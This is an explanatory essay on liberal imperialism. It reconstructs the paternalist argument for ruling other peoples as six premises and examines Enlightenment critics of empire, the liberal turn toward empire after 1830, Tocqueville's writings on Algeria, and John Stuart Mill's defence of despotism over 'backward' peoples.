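# Liberal imperialism and the argument for ruling other peoples for their own good

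## What does liberal imperialism claim?

Liberal imperialism is the defence of ruling other peoples by appeal to liberal aims such as progress, liberty and good government. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version in the mid-nineteenth century, arguing that a free and advanced nation may rightly govern a less advanced people without their consent, provided its rule improves them and prepares them to govern themselves. British officials in India, French officials in West Africa and American officials in the Philippines all offered versions of this argument. It is in tension with the liberal belief that governments need the consent of the governed. Prévost and Sharpe (2024), in *Liberal Politics and Empire*, find that a belief in universal freedom and justice can turn into a wish to export them, through empire if necessary, but that a commitment to peace and non-aggression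 often made Liberals critics of expansion.

The name also has a narrower use. Around 1900, a faction of the British Liberal Party close to the former prime minister Lord Rosebery called itself the Liberal Imperialists. This faction is a small part of the subject.

A few dates give the setting:

- 1757: The East India Company, a British trading corporation, defeats the ruler of Bengal at Plassey and becomes the strongest power in the province.
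- 1818: British forces defeat the Marathas, their last serious rival in India.
- 1830: France invades Algiers.
- 1857–58: A great uprising shakes British rule in India, and the Crown takes over the government from the Company.
- 1884–85: European powers meet in Berlin and agree on rules for claiming African territory.
- 1898: The United States defeats Spain and takes the Philippines.
- 1919: The victors of the First World War put former German and Ottoman lands under "mandates", a form of trusteeship, meaning rule that the ruler holds as a trust for the ruled.
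- 1947: India and Pakistan become independent.
- 1960: Seventeen African countries become independent, and the United Nations General Assembly declares that a lack of preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

### Definitions

Liberalism here means the tradition of political thought mainly concerned with individual freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism*, a core doctrine of liberalism is that all individuals share a capacity for reason and self-government.

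The political scientist Michael Doyle defines an empire as a relationship of effective political control that one political society imposes on another. Doyle (2025) calls the controlling society the metropole and the controlled one the periphery. Control can be effective even when a local prince keeps the throne, if a foreign adviser makes the decisions. Colonialism is the direct form of empire, in which the metropole governs through its own administration and sometimes sends settlers.

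Writers often treat "imperialism" and "colonialism" as synonyms, and those who distinguish them do so in different ways. "Colony" comes from the Latin *colonus*, a farmer, and "imperialism" from *imperium*, command. Some scholars therefore reserve "colonialism" for places with many European settlers, such as Algeria or Australia, and "imperialism" for places that foreigners governed without settling. Lenin and later Marxists used "imperialism" for a stage of capitalism, which is why people can speak of American imperialism in countries that Americans don't govern.

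Paternalism means overriding someone's will for that person's own good. A doctor who forces medicine on a patient for the patient's own sake is acting paternalistically, but one who confines a patient to protect the neighbours is not. Likewise, a state that occupies its neighbour to give it better courts claims to help the neighbour, while one that does so to stop cross-border raids claims to protect itself.

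The civilizing mission (in French, *mission civilisatrice*) is the claim that advanced nations have a duty to bring civilization to others, by ruling them if necessary. A defence of empire does not require so strong a claim, since a ruler could be permitted to govern another people without having a duty to do so.

### The paternalist argument in six premises

The case for ruling a people for its own good can be reconstructed as six premises. Defenders of empire usually combined several of them and left others unstated.

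1. The gap premise: the ruling society has better institutions or knowledge than the ruled one. Evidence that the ruled society's courts, farms or schools served its members about as well would defeat it, and so would an argument that "better" measured only likeness to the ruler.
2. The incapacity premise: the ruled people cannot at present govern or improve itself. A working government before the conquest, or a record of reform without foreigners, would defeat it.
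3. The benefit premise: foreign rule will in fact improve the ruled people's condition or capacities. Figures on income, famine, health and schooling could defeat it, but only beside an estimate of what would have happened without foreign rule.
4. The trust premise: the ruler will govern for the ruled and not for itself, although the ruled cannot remove it. Evidence that rulers served themselves when the two interests clashed would defeat it, as would an argument that no institution can hold such a ruler to its purpose.
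5. The exit premise: the rule will end once the people can govern itself. Rulers who kept raising the test of readiness would defeat it, and so would proof that foreign rule wears away the abilities it is supposed to build.
6. The permission premise: the benefit is enough to license ruling people who have not agreed to it. This is a moral claim, so no statistic can defeat it. An opponent has to argue that a people's claim to self-determination, to decide its own political status and institutions, outweighs the benefit, or that the imposition wrongs people even when it helps them.

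Parts of this argument are much older than liberalism. In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent IV taught that non-Christians had rightful dominion over themselves and their property, but lost it if they proved unable to govern themselves by principles any reasonable person would recognize. Spanish conquerors of the Americas later cited nakedness and alleged cannibalism as proof of this inability, which is the incapacity premise in the language of natural law. Dominican missionaries attacked what amounts to the trust premise. They saw slave labour everywhere and hardly any religious instruction, while the indigenous population of Hispaniola fell from 250,000 to 15,000 in two decades, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The nineteenth-century version replaced salvation with improvement and promised that foreign rule would end in self-government.

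### Why the conclusion needs all six

Liberal imperialism claims that a foreign ruler may rightly govern a particular people now, for that people's own good. Showing that the ruler has better institutions supports only a much weaker claim, because a society may be able to adopt those institutions without foreign rule. After 1868, for example, Japan hired large numbers of foreign engineers, lawyers and military instructors, and sent them home when it had learned what it wanted. The defender of empire must therefore also show that the people cannot make such improvements itself. Showing this incapacity is not enough on its own either, because the foreign ruler may also govern badly.

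A ruler who governs for the ruled will presumably do them good, but a ruler can also benefit them while pursuing its own ends, so the benefit premise can hold without the trust premise. Karl Marx took this view of British rule in his newspaper articles on India in the 1850s. He thought that greed drove it and that it worked through cruelty, yet he expected it to break up an oppressive old order and in time to bring investment in production and infrastructure. He did not derive a right to rule from this. In a passage quoted in Stuenkel (2013), *Book review*, he put aside whether the English had a right to conquer India and asked only whether their conquest was preferable to a Turkish, Persian or Russian one. The defender needs the trust premise to derive a right from a forecast of progress, because people who cannot remove their ruler depend on its purposes whenever its profit conflicts with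 their welfare.

A defender could drop the premise that imperial rule should end once a people is fit for self-government, and say that some peoples never will be. Many imperialists believed this. But the argument would then no longer be liberal, because it would deny that everyone has the capacity for self-government.

The remaining premise is that the colonizer is permitted to rule. If a man manages money badly, and a neighbour who manages it well would run his accounts honestly and return them in better order, most people would still deny that the neighbour may seize the accounts. Someone who accepts the first five premises about a colony must still explain why a whole people has less protection than this man, or why its plight is more like that of a child or an unconscious patient.

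A critic needs to defeat only one of the six premises, and confidence in the conclusion can never exceed confidence in the weakest of them. If a person were 80 per cent sure of each premise, and the premises were independent, the chance of all six being true would be about 26 per cent. The true figure would be higher because the premises are related, and anyone convinced of the gap is more likely to believe in the incapacity. Still, a defender who finds each premise only plausible has much weaker grounds for believing the conclusion.

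### Other defences of empire

Many defences of empire made no appeal to the welfare of the ruled. The political theorist Duncan Bell, in *Ideologies of Empire* (2013), distinguishes ideologies that justify empire from those concerned with governing it and those that resist it. Defence-in-Depth's *Liberal Interventions and the Relevance of Imperial History* (2017) lists three of Bell's types of justification: "commercial-exploitative", "realist-geopolitical" and "liberal-civilizational". The paternalist argument belongs to the last. A somewhat finer division shows that each defence implies a different date for ending imperial rule.

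| Defence | Ground for ruling | When the ground lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Victory in war gives a title | When another power wins the territory |
| Trade | Rule opens or protects markets | When it costs more than it returns |
| Settlement | Emigrants need land | Hardly ever, once settlers have arrived |
| National glory | Colonies raise the nation's standing | When they stop doing so |
| Self-defence | Rivals or raiders would use the territory | When the threat passes |
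| Paternalist argument | Rule improves the ruled | When they can govern themselves |

The trade defence has a long history. In the sixteenth century, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria rejected the Pope's grant of the Americas to Spain because he believed all human beings share the capacity for reason, but he allowed war against peoples who shut out peaceful traders and missionaries. In 1953 the historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued that British free trade worked in a comparable way, leading to informal control of new territories where possible and annexation where not. Other historians replied that the leading advocates of free trade, Richard Cobden and John Bright, had opposed imperial expansion.

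Alexis de Tocqueville, the French author of *Democracy in America*, combined several of the other defences. He wanted colonies in Algeria because they would raise France's stature against England, take in a surplus population that caused disorder at home, and stir a patriotism strong enough to offset materialism and class conflict. After a visit in 1841 he conceded that "we are now fighting far more barbarously than the Arabs themselves", but he continued to support the war, including the burning of crops and the seizure of unarmed civilians. His concession would severely undermine the paternalist argument, but Tocqueville, though a liberal, did not rely on that argument or defend empire on liberal grounds.

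Actual empires were justified on several of these grounds at once, and individual imperialists combined them too. Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate who became a symbol of British expansion in southern Africa, gave money to both the Liberal Party and the Irish Parliamentary Party because, as Prévost and Sharpe note, he supported colonial self-government within the empire.

Mixed motives make an empire hard to judge. A colony can profit its ruler and still leave its own people better off, so proof of profit does not refute the paternalist argument, as critics sometimes assume. Profit is evidence mainly against the trust premise, and strong evidence only where officials chose revenue at the people's expense. Defenders are tempted to change their argument when the evidence turns against it. A government may say it stays to educate a people and then, when the schools turn out to be few, say it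 stays to keep a rival out. It has then changed its conclusion as well as its reason, because the rival's ambitions have no bearing on whether the people can govern themselves.

The most informative cases are therefore those in which the grounds conflict. Tocqueville recommended reserving the most fertile land in Algeria for French colonists, under a separate set of laws. The aim of settlement explains such a policy, but the good of the Algerians does not. Much public argument in Britain fails to separate the grounds in this way. Prévost and Sharpe complain that since about 2015 it has often been reduced to whether the empire was a "good thing" or a "bad thing", a question that leaves no room for someone who accepts that there was, say, a gap in medical knowledge but denies that it gave anyone permission to rule.

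### Does liberalism lead to empire?

Scholars have spent more effort on whether liberals were bound to come up with the six premises than on whether the premises are true.

The political theorist Uday Singh Mehta, in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), traced liberal imperialism to liberalism itself. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, liberal imperialism came from joining the idea that everyone has the capacity for reason and self-government with the idea that this capacity emerges only at a certain stage of a society's development. This allows a liberal to affirm that Indians are equal in principle and still deny them a vote. Mehta did not hold that a liberal must be an imperialist, but by Stuenkel's reading he claimed that the urge is internal to liberalism, because the wish to better the world is so basic to it and is always in tension with tolerance.

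Several historians called this ahistorical. Prévost and Sharpe report the complaint that Mehta overlooked the ambivalence of Adam Smith, Jeremy Bentham and Immanuel Kant about conquest. Stuenkel adds that Marx defended foreign intervention in "backward" societies without being a liberal, and that liberal talk of self-determination later fed the Indian independence movement. The idea of stages of development was not exclusive to liberals either, since the conservative Edmund Burke also used it. These objections show that liberalism was neither necessary nor sufficient for the paternalist argument. They are weaker against the more modest claim that liberalism carries a constant temptation to make that argument.

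The Italian philosopher Domenico Losurdo, who wrote *Liberalism: A Counter-History* (2005), made a harsher charge in *Between Liberty and Slavery*. He starts from John C. Calhoun, an American vice president who praised individual liberty and minority rights and called slavery "a positive good". If slavery disqualifies Calhoun as a liberal, Losurdo argues, it is hard to count John Locke as one, since he held shares in the slave-trading Royal African Company. If Calhoun does count, liberalism cannot simply mean the defence of everyone's freedom. Losurdo concludes that liberalism was the creed of a "community of the free", which governed itself and held absolute power over those outside it: slaves, colonial peoples, and for a long time the European poor. On this view, empire needs no special explanation, and the incapacity premise mostly marked the community's border. That border moved when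 the excluded forced it to, as they did in the slave revolution in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti).

Losurdo gives strong evidence of what leading liberals did and owned, but this evidence is weaker support for a claim about what liberal principles imply. To rebut the excuse that everyone at the time was indifferent to slavery, he cites the Marquis de Condorcet in France and John Millar in Scotland, who both denounced slavery. Both argued from premises that most historians would call liberal.

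Jennifer Pitts, a political scientist, attributes liberal support for empire to the period in which it arose. *A Turn to Empire* (2005) contrasts the prominent critics of empire in the 1780s with the defenders who had replaced them by the 1830s. In *Liberalism and empire*, a paper on Tocqueville and Algeria, she argues that a fixed set of assumptions cannot explain such varied positions. Liberalism "does not lead ineluctably either to imperialism or anti-imperialism", she writes, so the explanation has to come from the pressures and anxieties of particular moments. A defender of Mehta could answer that the urge to empire may be constant even if liberals act on it only when they have the opportunity. Britain did not have unchallenged power in India until 1818, and Stuenkel dates the paternal tone in liberal writing to the years after that, so the timing fits both accounts. The historian Theodore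 Koditschek, reviewing Pitts's book, thought the shift was more gradual than she had described.

Bell's work, collected in *Reordering the World* (2016), undermines the idea that liberals shared a single position on empire that could turn. They disagreed about empire throughout, and they had different parts of it in mind. Bell focuses on settler colonialism, whereas Mehta had concentrated on India. Many Victorian liberals thought Canada, Australia and New Zealand were the better part of the empire because their colonists governed themselves. A liberal could therefore doubt every premise of the paternalist argument for ruling Bengal and still enthusiastically support empire in Australia as a project of settlement, without considering the Aboriginal peoples.

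## Why did liberals turn from criticising empire to defending it?

Pitts contrasts the critics of the 1780s with the defenders of the 1830s by looking at a handful of famous writers, so it matters a good deal why each critic objected to empire. Some thought it was unjust whatever its results. Others thought it cost too much, or that Europeans behaved badly when they were strong and far from home. Objections about cost and conduct could lose their force when circumstances changed, and by 1830 circumstances had changed a great deal.

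### The critics

The French philosopher Denis Diderot wrote some of the harshest criticism of empire, published anonymously in the abbé Raynal's *Histoire des deux Indes*, a history of European trade and conquest overseas that first appeared in 1770. In *Enlightenment against Empire* (2003), the political theorist Sankar Muthu reads Diderot as explaining how distance from home changes people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this reading, Diderot thought that laws and social disapproval keep people to moral rules. Colonists had left both behind, so their habits of restraint weakened and they became capable of extreme brutality. If he was right, the trust premise can fail even when the colonists are ordinary men.

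Diderot also refused to treat unfamiliar customs as a sign of incapacity. Every society has to balance selfishness against sociability and cope with its surroundings, and he thought there were countless workable ways to do so. He believed settlers could rightly occupy empty land, but foreigners had no right to enter land that others already filled. European traders had shown themselves "dangerous as guests".

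In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) Kant made it a principle of law that anyone may visit any country and seek dealings with its people, because human beings share the surface of a globe and cannot keep moving away from one another for ever. The hosts may not treat a peaceful visitor as an enemy, but they may turn him away if this does not destroy him, and he may settle only by special agreement. Kant complained that the commercial states of Europe treated visiting and conquering as the same thing. They counted the inhabitants of America and the Cape as nothing. In India they brought in foreign soldiers under the pretence of setting up trading ventures, and then spread war, famine and rebellion. He thought China and Japan were wise to keep such visitors out.

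Kant did not think all ways of living were equally good. Earlier in the same essay he expressed contempt for "savages" who preferred lawless freedom to life under law. He therefore accepted something like the gap premise but still rejected conquest, because he held that hospitality is a matter of right, not philanthropy. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he considered the defence that colonizers bring culture to uncivilized peoples, and answered that good intentions cannot wash away the injustice of the means. This answer rejects the permission premise outright. According to *Kant's Anti-Colonialism Based on the Limited Scope of the Individual Right to Hospitality*, colonialism is central to his law of world citizenship, and during the American war of 1776–83 he passionately defended the colonies' independence against an Englishman named Green.

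The Scottish economist Adam Smith reasoned more from power and money. In *Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that the European discoveries had brought dreadful misfortunes on the peoples of the East and West Indies. He attributed these to an accident of timing, since Europeans happened to be so much stronger that they could commit every sort of injustice with impunity. He hoped that the peoples they oppressed would grow stronger, or Europe weaker, until mutual fear led nations to show one another some respect. He also argued, in *Book IV*, that founding an empire to raise up customers was a project fit only for a nation "whose government is influenced by shopkeepers", since it took lives and money from everyone else. Smith did endorse settlement in North America, as Ince (2016) points out in *Adam Smith, Settler Colonialism, and Cosmopolitan Overstretch*.

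Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism (the doctrine that laws are good in so far as they promote happiness), used almost every available argument against empire in *Emancipate your colonies!* He addressed it to the French National Convention in 1793, asking why the French, having chosen their own government, would not let other people choose theirs. He argued that France had no right to govern its colonies, that the colonies neither wanted its rule nor gained by it, and that the French got nothing from possessions they could not afford to keep. But he made an exception for the French posts in India. He doubted that the Declaration of the Rights of Man would translate into Sanskrit, and he thought that if the inhabitants must have masters, the English East India Company might be the least bad available.

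Benjamin Constant, the Swiss-born French liberal, had Napoleon's wars in Europe in mind when he published *The Spirit of Conquest and Usurpation* in 1814. He argued that commerce had replaced war as the way modern nations get what they want, so a conqueror had to hide his ambition behind pretexts such as national honour or the rounding off of frontiers. Constant also noticed that modern conquerors demanded the same laws and regulations across the empire. He thought this uniformity hurt the conquered more deeply than the old practice of taking tribute and leaving customs alone. His argument applies easily to a French administration in Algiers, but he died in December 1830, five months after the French army took the city.

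### What had changed by 1830

Many eighteenth-century writers, especially Scots, believed that societies progress from hunting to herding, then to farming and finally to commerce, rising from "savagery" through "barbarism" to "civilization". Writers could hold this theory without supporting empire. Smith was one of its leading proponents, and Pitts argues that he used it without ranking peoples by worth, because he saw the customs of each stage as reasonable responses to its circumstances.

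The Marquis de Condorcet was more confident about where history was heading. In his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, he divided it into ten epochs and expected the last to bring equality among nations. He condemned European monopolies and greed and looked forward to the independence of the colonies. Yet he supposed that whole peoples were waiting for Europeans to bring them the means of civilization, and that European settlers would either civilize the "savage" nations around them or cause them to disappear, even without conquest. Condorcet, though a critic of empire, had thus already supplied the gap premise and much of the benefit premise.

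James Mill, a Scottish follower of Bentham and the father of John Stuart Mill, turned the sequence into a ranking of civilizations. His *History of British India* (1817) judged the law, religion, taxation, arts and sciences of the Hindus by how far each served useful ends, because he took the pursuit of utility to be the measure of civilization. On nearly every count he placed the Hindus below both the Muslims who had ruled much of India before the British and the Europeans of the feudal age. His main target was Sir William Jones, a British judge in Calcutta who had taught Europeans to admire Sanskrit literature. Mill had never been to India and knew none of its languages. He considered this an advantage, arguing that a qualified man could learn more about the country from a year's reading in England than from a lifetime there.

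A single scale of this kind let Mill treat a low mark for astronomy or poetry as evidence that Indians could not govern themselves. He had already written in 1810 that the only government fit for India was an arbitrary one, tempered by European honour and intelligence. He still shared Bentham's doubts about whether colonies were profitable, but he no longer thought them a reason to leave, because he now believed that Indians needed British government even if Britain could do without the revenue. In 1819 he took a post at the East India Company, where his son later joined him.

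Machinery made Mill's ranking easier to believe. When Smith was writing, Indian weavers still exported cloth to much of the world, but by the 1830s Lancashire mills were selling cotton in India. The equality of force Smith had hoped for was further off than ever. Europeans could now point to steam engines as well as victories as proof that they were ahead. They were ahead in technique, but that had no bearing on whether Bengalis could run their own courts.

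Britain and France also now held large conquered populations. Diderot and Kant had written mostly about slave islands, trading companies and the dispossession of native Americans. After 1818 the East India Company ruled or supervised most of India, and a liberal who disapproved of how Britain had acquired it still had to decide what to do next. Bentham's pamphlet, first sold to the public in 1830, shows how this affected one liberal. In a postscript dated 24 June 1829, he stood by his old opinion as a citizen of Great Britain and Ireland, but reversed it as a citizen of an empire with some sixty million subjects in India. He offered little argument beyond the numbers and did not consider whether those subjects agreed.

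### How good is Pitts's explanation?

Pitts attributes the turn to the pressures and anxieties of particular moments. Muthu's reading raises a difficulty for any such explanation, because he regards the anti-imperialism of Diderot, Kant and their German contemporary Johann Gottfried Herder as an anomaly with few predecessors and few heirs. On that view, European thinkers went back to normal after 1800, and the question is why the earlier critics opposed empire. Muthu attributes their opposition to a belief that human beings are by nature makers of culture, and that nobody can rank whole cultures on one scale.

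The dates give Muthu some support. Diderot died in 1784, Smith in 1790 and Kant in 1804, so the later defenders of empire were mostly different people. Bentham is the clearest case of a major writer who changed sides, and even he had excepted India from his early criticism. Still, Muthu's and Pitts's accounts are more compatible than they first appear. The critics Muthu studies had denied that a scale of civilisation like James Mill's was possible, and Pitts can explain why Mill's scale found so many readers when it did.

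Liberals who lived through the same changes did not all draw the same conclusion. Amédée Desjobert, a deputy from Normandy and a disciple of the free-trade economist Jean-Baptiste Say, opposed the colonization of Algeria in a series of books from 1837 onwards and in many speeches in the Chamber of Deputies. He argued that settlement would drain the treasury, and that it could not succeed unless the French drove out or destroyed the Arabs, whom he regarded as a nation with a claim to its own government. He combined arguments about cost and right, as critics of empire had in the 1790s, but he did so while the conquest was already under way.

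Desjobert had read the same kind of books as his opponents, lived in the same industrial age and sat in the parliament of the same conquering state. Theories of progress, industrial machinery and the possession of colonies therefore cannot by themselves explain what anyone thought about Algeria. Pitts's explanation fits this case better, because Desjobert and his liberal opponents differed in what they feared for France. It fits James Mill less well, since he showed little anxiety about Britain's standing and seems to have reached his position mainly through his theory of civilization.

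### Tocqueville on Algeria

Tocqueville is the best example for Pitts's argument. He published two letters on Algeria in 1837, while campaigning for a seat in the Chamber that he did not win until 1839. Welch notes in *Out of Africa* that Tocqueville wrote the first letter to bolster his candidacy and had to admit in it that he had never seen Africa.

Tocqueville began his *Second Letter on Algeria* (Tikhanov Library) by imagining that the Emperor of China had conquered France, burned the public records unread, and deported every official from the ministers down to the village constables. The emperor would be unable to govern the country, and the French, without their officials, would be unable to govern themselves. Tocqueville wrote that France had done precisely this in Algiers when it shipped the Turkish ruling class to Asia and destroyed the registers. French officials then no longer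 knew what the state owned. Unable to collect the old taxes, they extorted money by methods "far more Turkish than any Turk has ever used".

The letter contains a version of the incapacity premise. Tocqueville thought the Arabs had lost the habit of governing themselves under three centuries of Turkish rule, and that anarchy followed when the Turks left. But he also described how the tribes of the west had gathered within a few years and chosen their own leader, the twenty-five-year-old Abd-el-Kader, who was building a state. This suggests that they could govern themselves, but Tocqueville did not welcome it. He wanted the French to recreate government among the independent Arabs, since anarchy was painful to them and dangerous to France. For the sake of French security, however, he thought it more important that they never unite under one man. He wanted at least three or four leaders, each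 relying on French support.

Tocqueville was still hopeful about Algeria in 1837. He thought that because Arabs sold land cheaply, the French could settle among them without violence, and that the "two races" would in time merge into a single people. He promised his readers "a great monument to the glory of our fatherland".

By 1841 Tocqueville had given up hope that the French and the Arabs of Algeria would merge into one people. In 1840 the other great powers had settled a crisis over Egypt without France, and many in Paris felt humiliated. Tocqueville wrote to John Stuart Mill in March 1841 that a democratic nation must not grow used to giving up its greatness for the sake of its comfort. He then travelled to Algeria and wrote a long essay, which begins by claiming that the world would see a French withdrawal as a sign of decline. A central worry of *Democracy in America* was that citizens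 absorbed in private gain would stop caring about anything larger, and he hoped colonies would counter this by stirring patriotism.

In his essay on Algeria, Tocqueville was frank about what holding the colony required. Shatz (2022), in *From the London Review of Books, 7 July 2022*, quotes him calling the army's attacks on crops and civilians "unfortunate necessities" that any people at war with the Arabs would have to accept. Tocqueville added that without a European population the French would only be camping on the African coast, so colonization and war had to proceed together. His justification was little more than a sentence claiming that the right of war allowed an army to ravage the country. He objected strongly to arbitrary military rule over the French colonists, who he thought needed secure property and something like the civil rights they had at home, but the Algerians were to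 live under martial law. Shatz concludes that Tocqueville's imperialism "went hand in hand with his liberalism", which is true of the half of the essay about the colonists.

In 1847 Tocqueville reported to the Chamber for a commission on military spending in Algeria, where the army had grown from 18,000 men in the first years of the conquest to 101,000 in 1846. The report, which his widow printed in *Études économiques, politiques et littéraires*, is his most searching work on the subject. Several members of the commission denied that ruling Algeria was of any use to France, but the majority declined to reopen the question and took it as proven that French rule must continue. Tocqueville then described, without apparent discomfort, how the army had learned to subdue a mobile population by seizing harvests, herds and people, since it could not occupy houses.

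Tocqueville was scathing about the French administration in Algeria. He wrote that it had wrecked Algerian towns more thoroughly than the fighting had. Officials had collected title deeds for checking and never returned them. Near Algiers they had taken very fertile land from Arabs and given it to Europeans, who rented it back to the same Arabs, making them tenants on their fathers' property. France had pushed tribes off their territory even when they had fought on its side, and it had not paid the compensation it promised. Tocqueville judged that Muslim society in Africa had been backward and imperfect but not uncivilized, and that the French had made it "more wretched, more disorderly, more ignorant and more barbarous" than they found it.

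He supported this with General Bedeau's figures comparing the city of Constantine at its capture in 1837 with the city some ten years later. Bedeau had served in the province.

| Constantine | 1837 | About 1847 |
|---|---|---|
| Students in secondary and higher education | 600–700 | 60 |
| Primary schools | 90 | 30 |
| Primary pupils | 1,300–1,400 | 350 |

The figures cover one city in the decade after French troops stormed it, so flight and fighting must account for some of the fall. But Tocqueville also blamed the administration, which had taken over the revenues of the pious foundations that paid for schools and charity all over Algeria and diverted part of the money. This is unusually good evidence against the benefit premise because Tocqueville supported the conquest and identified the mechanism.

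His remedies were mild. He wanted the French to help Muslims rebuild their own schools instead of forcing them into French ones, to pay for the land they took, and to control land sales, because settlers who could deal freely bought land for next to nothing. He did not think the French had a duty to treat Muslims as equals. He argued that good treatment would also save money, since a less hostile population would need a smaller garrison. If the French treated the Algerians only as an obstacle, he warned, the country would become a walled arena in which one of the two peoples had to die.

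Tocqueville accepted the gap premise of the paternalist argument throughout. In 1837 he used the incapacity premise only in a temporary form, and in 1847 he attacked writers who thought Algerians incapable of any progress and asked the government and the Chambers to censure the doctrine officially. He believed that French rule could benefit Algerians, pointing to higher wages and better prices for their crops, but not that it had benefited them as a whole. He turned the trust premise into a duty to govern in their interest as well as that of France. The Stanford Encyclopedia's judgement that his support for colonialism rested entirely on French advantage is therefore too strong for 1847, though it fits his 1841 essay. He proposed no means by which Algerians could enforce the duty.

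Tocqueville did not rely on the permission premise, because he never claimed that benefiting the Algerians gave France the right to rule them. He based that right on conquest, and he thought France should stay because it was in the national interest. So when he found that the French had left Muslim society worse off, he blamed the officials and their methods but still supported the occupation. He did not rely on the exit premise either. He wrote that no government, however just, could quickly remove the hatred that foreign rule always arouses, so the first rule for the French must be to remain strong. At most, he hoped that Algerians would find the yoke easier to bear.

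## How could Mill defend both liberty and despotism?

Tocqueville based France's right to Algeria on conquest. His correspondent John Stuart Mill believed that improving a people could justify ruling it, and he developed the idea in unusual detail. Mill is also the best-known defender of individual liberty in English, and he argued for both liberty and this kind of rule on neighbouring pages of the same book.

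Mill worked for the East India Company from 1823, when he was seventeen, until Parliament took the government of India away from it in 1858. He drafted despatches to the Company's officials in India but never went there.

### The exemption in *On Liberty*

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) says that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people, never merely for his own good. But Mill wrote that this principle "is meant to apply only to human beings in the maturity of their faculties", which excluded children. He also excluded "backward states of society", because he thought a whole people could be under age. He called despotism "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that the despot aimed to improve them and actually did so.

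The first condition is a version of the trust premise. The second is a demanding version of the benefit premise, because the ruler must actually improve his subjects. Under it, a well-meaning ruler who fails never had the right to rule, and a conqueror cannot know in advance whether he will succeed. Mill did not say who should decide whether a despot had met the conditions, so in practice the despot would decide.

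Mill also made the exemption temporary. It ends once a people can improve through "free and equal discussion", which he thought all the nations his book was concerned with had long been able to do. Before that point, he thought the best a people could hope for was to obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne. Akbar was a Mughal emperor who ruled northern India from 1556 to 1605 and held debates at his court among Muslim, Hindu, Jain and Christian scholars. By Mill's own example, India had already had an improving despot, and he did not explain why it needed another two and a half centuries later.

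### Stages of society and the government each one needs

*Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) contains the theory behind the exemption. In chapter 2 Mill judged a government by how well it manages affairs with the people it has, and by whether it makes those people better. He thought good laws and courts looked much the same everywhere, but the training a people needed depended on its stage of development. He mocked the previous generation for defending democracy in England with arguments that would have applied equally to "Bedouins or Malays".

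Mill thought a people in "savage independence" had to learn first to obey and then to work steadily. In his view, only a nearly absolute ruler, often a foreigner, could teach them this. He granted that slavery might have taught steady work in very early societies, but called its use by any modern nation a relapse into something worse than barbarism. Slaves, he thought, had learned to obey a master who was watching them, but could not follow a general rule unsupervised. For them he proposed a "government of leading-strings", named after the straps adults used to hold up toddlers. Such a ruler keeps enough force in reserve to make people obey the law, but lets them manage most of their own work. Mill's examples were the Incas of Peru and the Jesuit missions of Paraguay. He considered leading-strings "only admissible as a means of gradually training the people to walk alone".

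Mill also warned that a government that carries people through one stage of progress may make them unfit for the next, a warning that applies to every empire. He thought this had happened in Egypt and China, where priests and paternal emperors had brought order and then stifled the independence of mind that further progress depended on. He believed the ancient Jews had escaped this fate because their prophets could denounce kings and priests.

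Chapter 4 deals with the obstacles to representative government. A people must want it, be willing to do what preserves it, and be able to perform the duties it imposes. Where most people care nothing for public affairs, they will use their votes for private advantage or vote as a local magnate tells them. Mill then describes peoples who might be able to sustain a parliament but would advance faster without one.

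| Condition of the people | What they lack | Government Mill thought best |
|---|---|---|
| "Savage independence" | Obedience and steady work | A nearly absolute ruler |
| Slavery | The habit of following general rules | Leading-strings |
| Passive submission to despots | Energy and a will to resist | A strong ruler who takes their side against local oppressors |
| Attachment only to village or district | A sense of shared national interests | A central monarch who consults representatives |
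| Willingness and ability to maintain free institutions | Nothing essential | Representative government |

Chapter 18, reprinted separately as *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, applies the theory to the empire. Mill thought that Canada and Australia, whose colonists resembled the British, should govern themselves, but that India should not. He argued that a good native despot was a rare accident, while an advanced nation ought to be able to supply one good ruler after another, each secure against rebellion and able to use what the nation had already learned. He called rulers who did not even aim at this standard "selfish usurpers".

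Mill saw the difficulties of foreign rule. "Foreigners do not feel with the people," he wrote, and he warned that a nation that tries to govern another directly will end up running it as a "human cattle farm" for its own profit. He proposed leaving India to a professional body like the East India Company.

### The argument step by step

Mill nowhere set out the whole argument in order, but its steps are these:

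1. The test of any institution is utility, by which Mill meant the permanent interests of human beings as creatures capable of progress. He gave up any appeal to rights independent of utility.
2. A government serves utility partly by managing present affairs well, but above all by helping its people to the next stage of improvement.
3. Freedom improves people who can learn from discussion. It does little for people who cannot yet do so.
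4. Such people improve fastest under a ruler who makes them learn what they lack.
5. Native rulers who would do this are rare, but an advanced nation can supply them steadily.
6. An advanced nation may therefore rule such a people for as long as its rule improves them and prepares them to do without it.

The first step serves as the permission premise. Mill would protect a man who manages his money badly from interference by a more competent neighbour, because adults usually know their own interests best and interference usually does harm. When those facts no longer hold, nothing else in Mill's theory protects him. Someone who thinks people have a claim to govern themselves whatever the results will therefore reject the argument without needing to know anything about India.

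A utilitarian has to examine the third, fourth and fifth steps, which are claims of fact. Mill gave surprisingly little evidence for them. His main historical example was Rome, where he asked whether Gaul and Spain would have been better off outside the empire and expected readers to say no. But Rome conquered Gaul for its own ends and never trained the Gauls for independence, so the example can show at most that conquest sometimes has good effects over several centuries.

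### Why outsiders cannot give a people freedom

Mill published the essay *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* in *Fraser's Magazine* in December 1859. He was annoyed that British ministers kept telling the world they would interfere abroad only where English interests were involved, and that they seemed to be obstructing the Suez Canal for the same reason. He thought this gave a false picture of a country he considered "incomparably the most conscientious of all nations". He then asked when one nation may interfere in another.

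Mill held that a free country should not, as a rule, send troops to help another civilized people overthrow its own rulers, because the intervention would probably do that people no good. A people shows that it is fit for free institutions when enough of its members will "brave labour and danger for their liberation". If too few will, freedom won for them by foreigners will not last, because nobody will be determined to defend it. The new government, or a general, will soon destroy the free institutions or keep them as empty forms. Fighting for freedom also teaches people to value it and to put their country's interest above their own.

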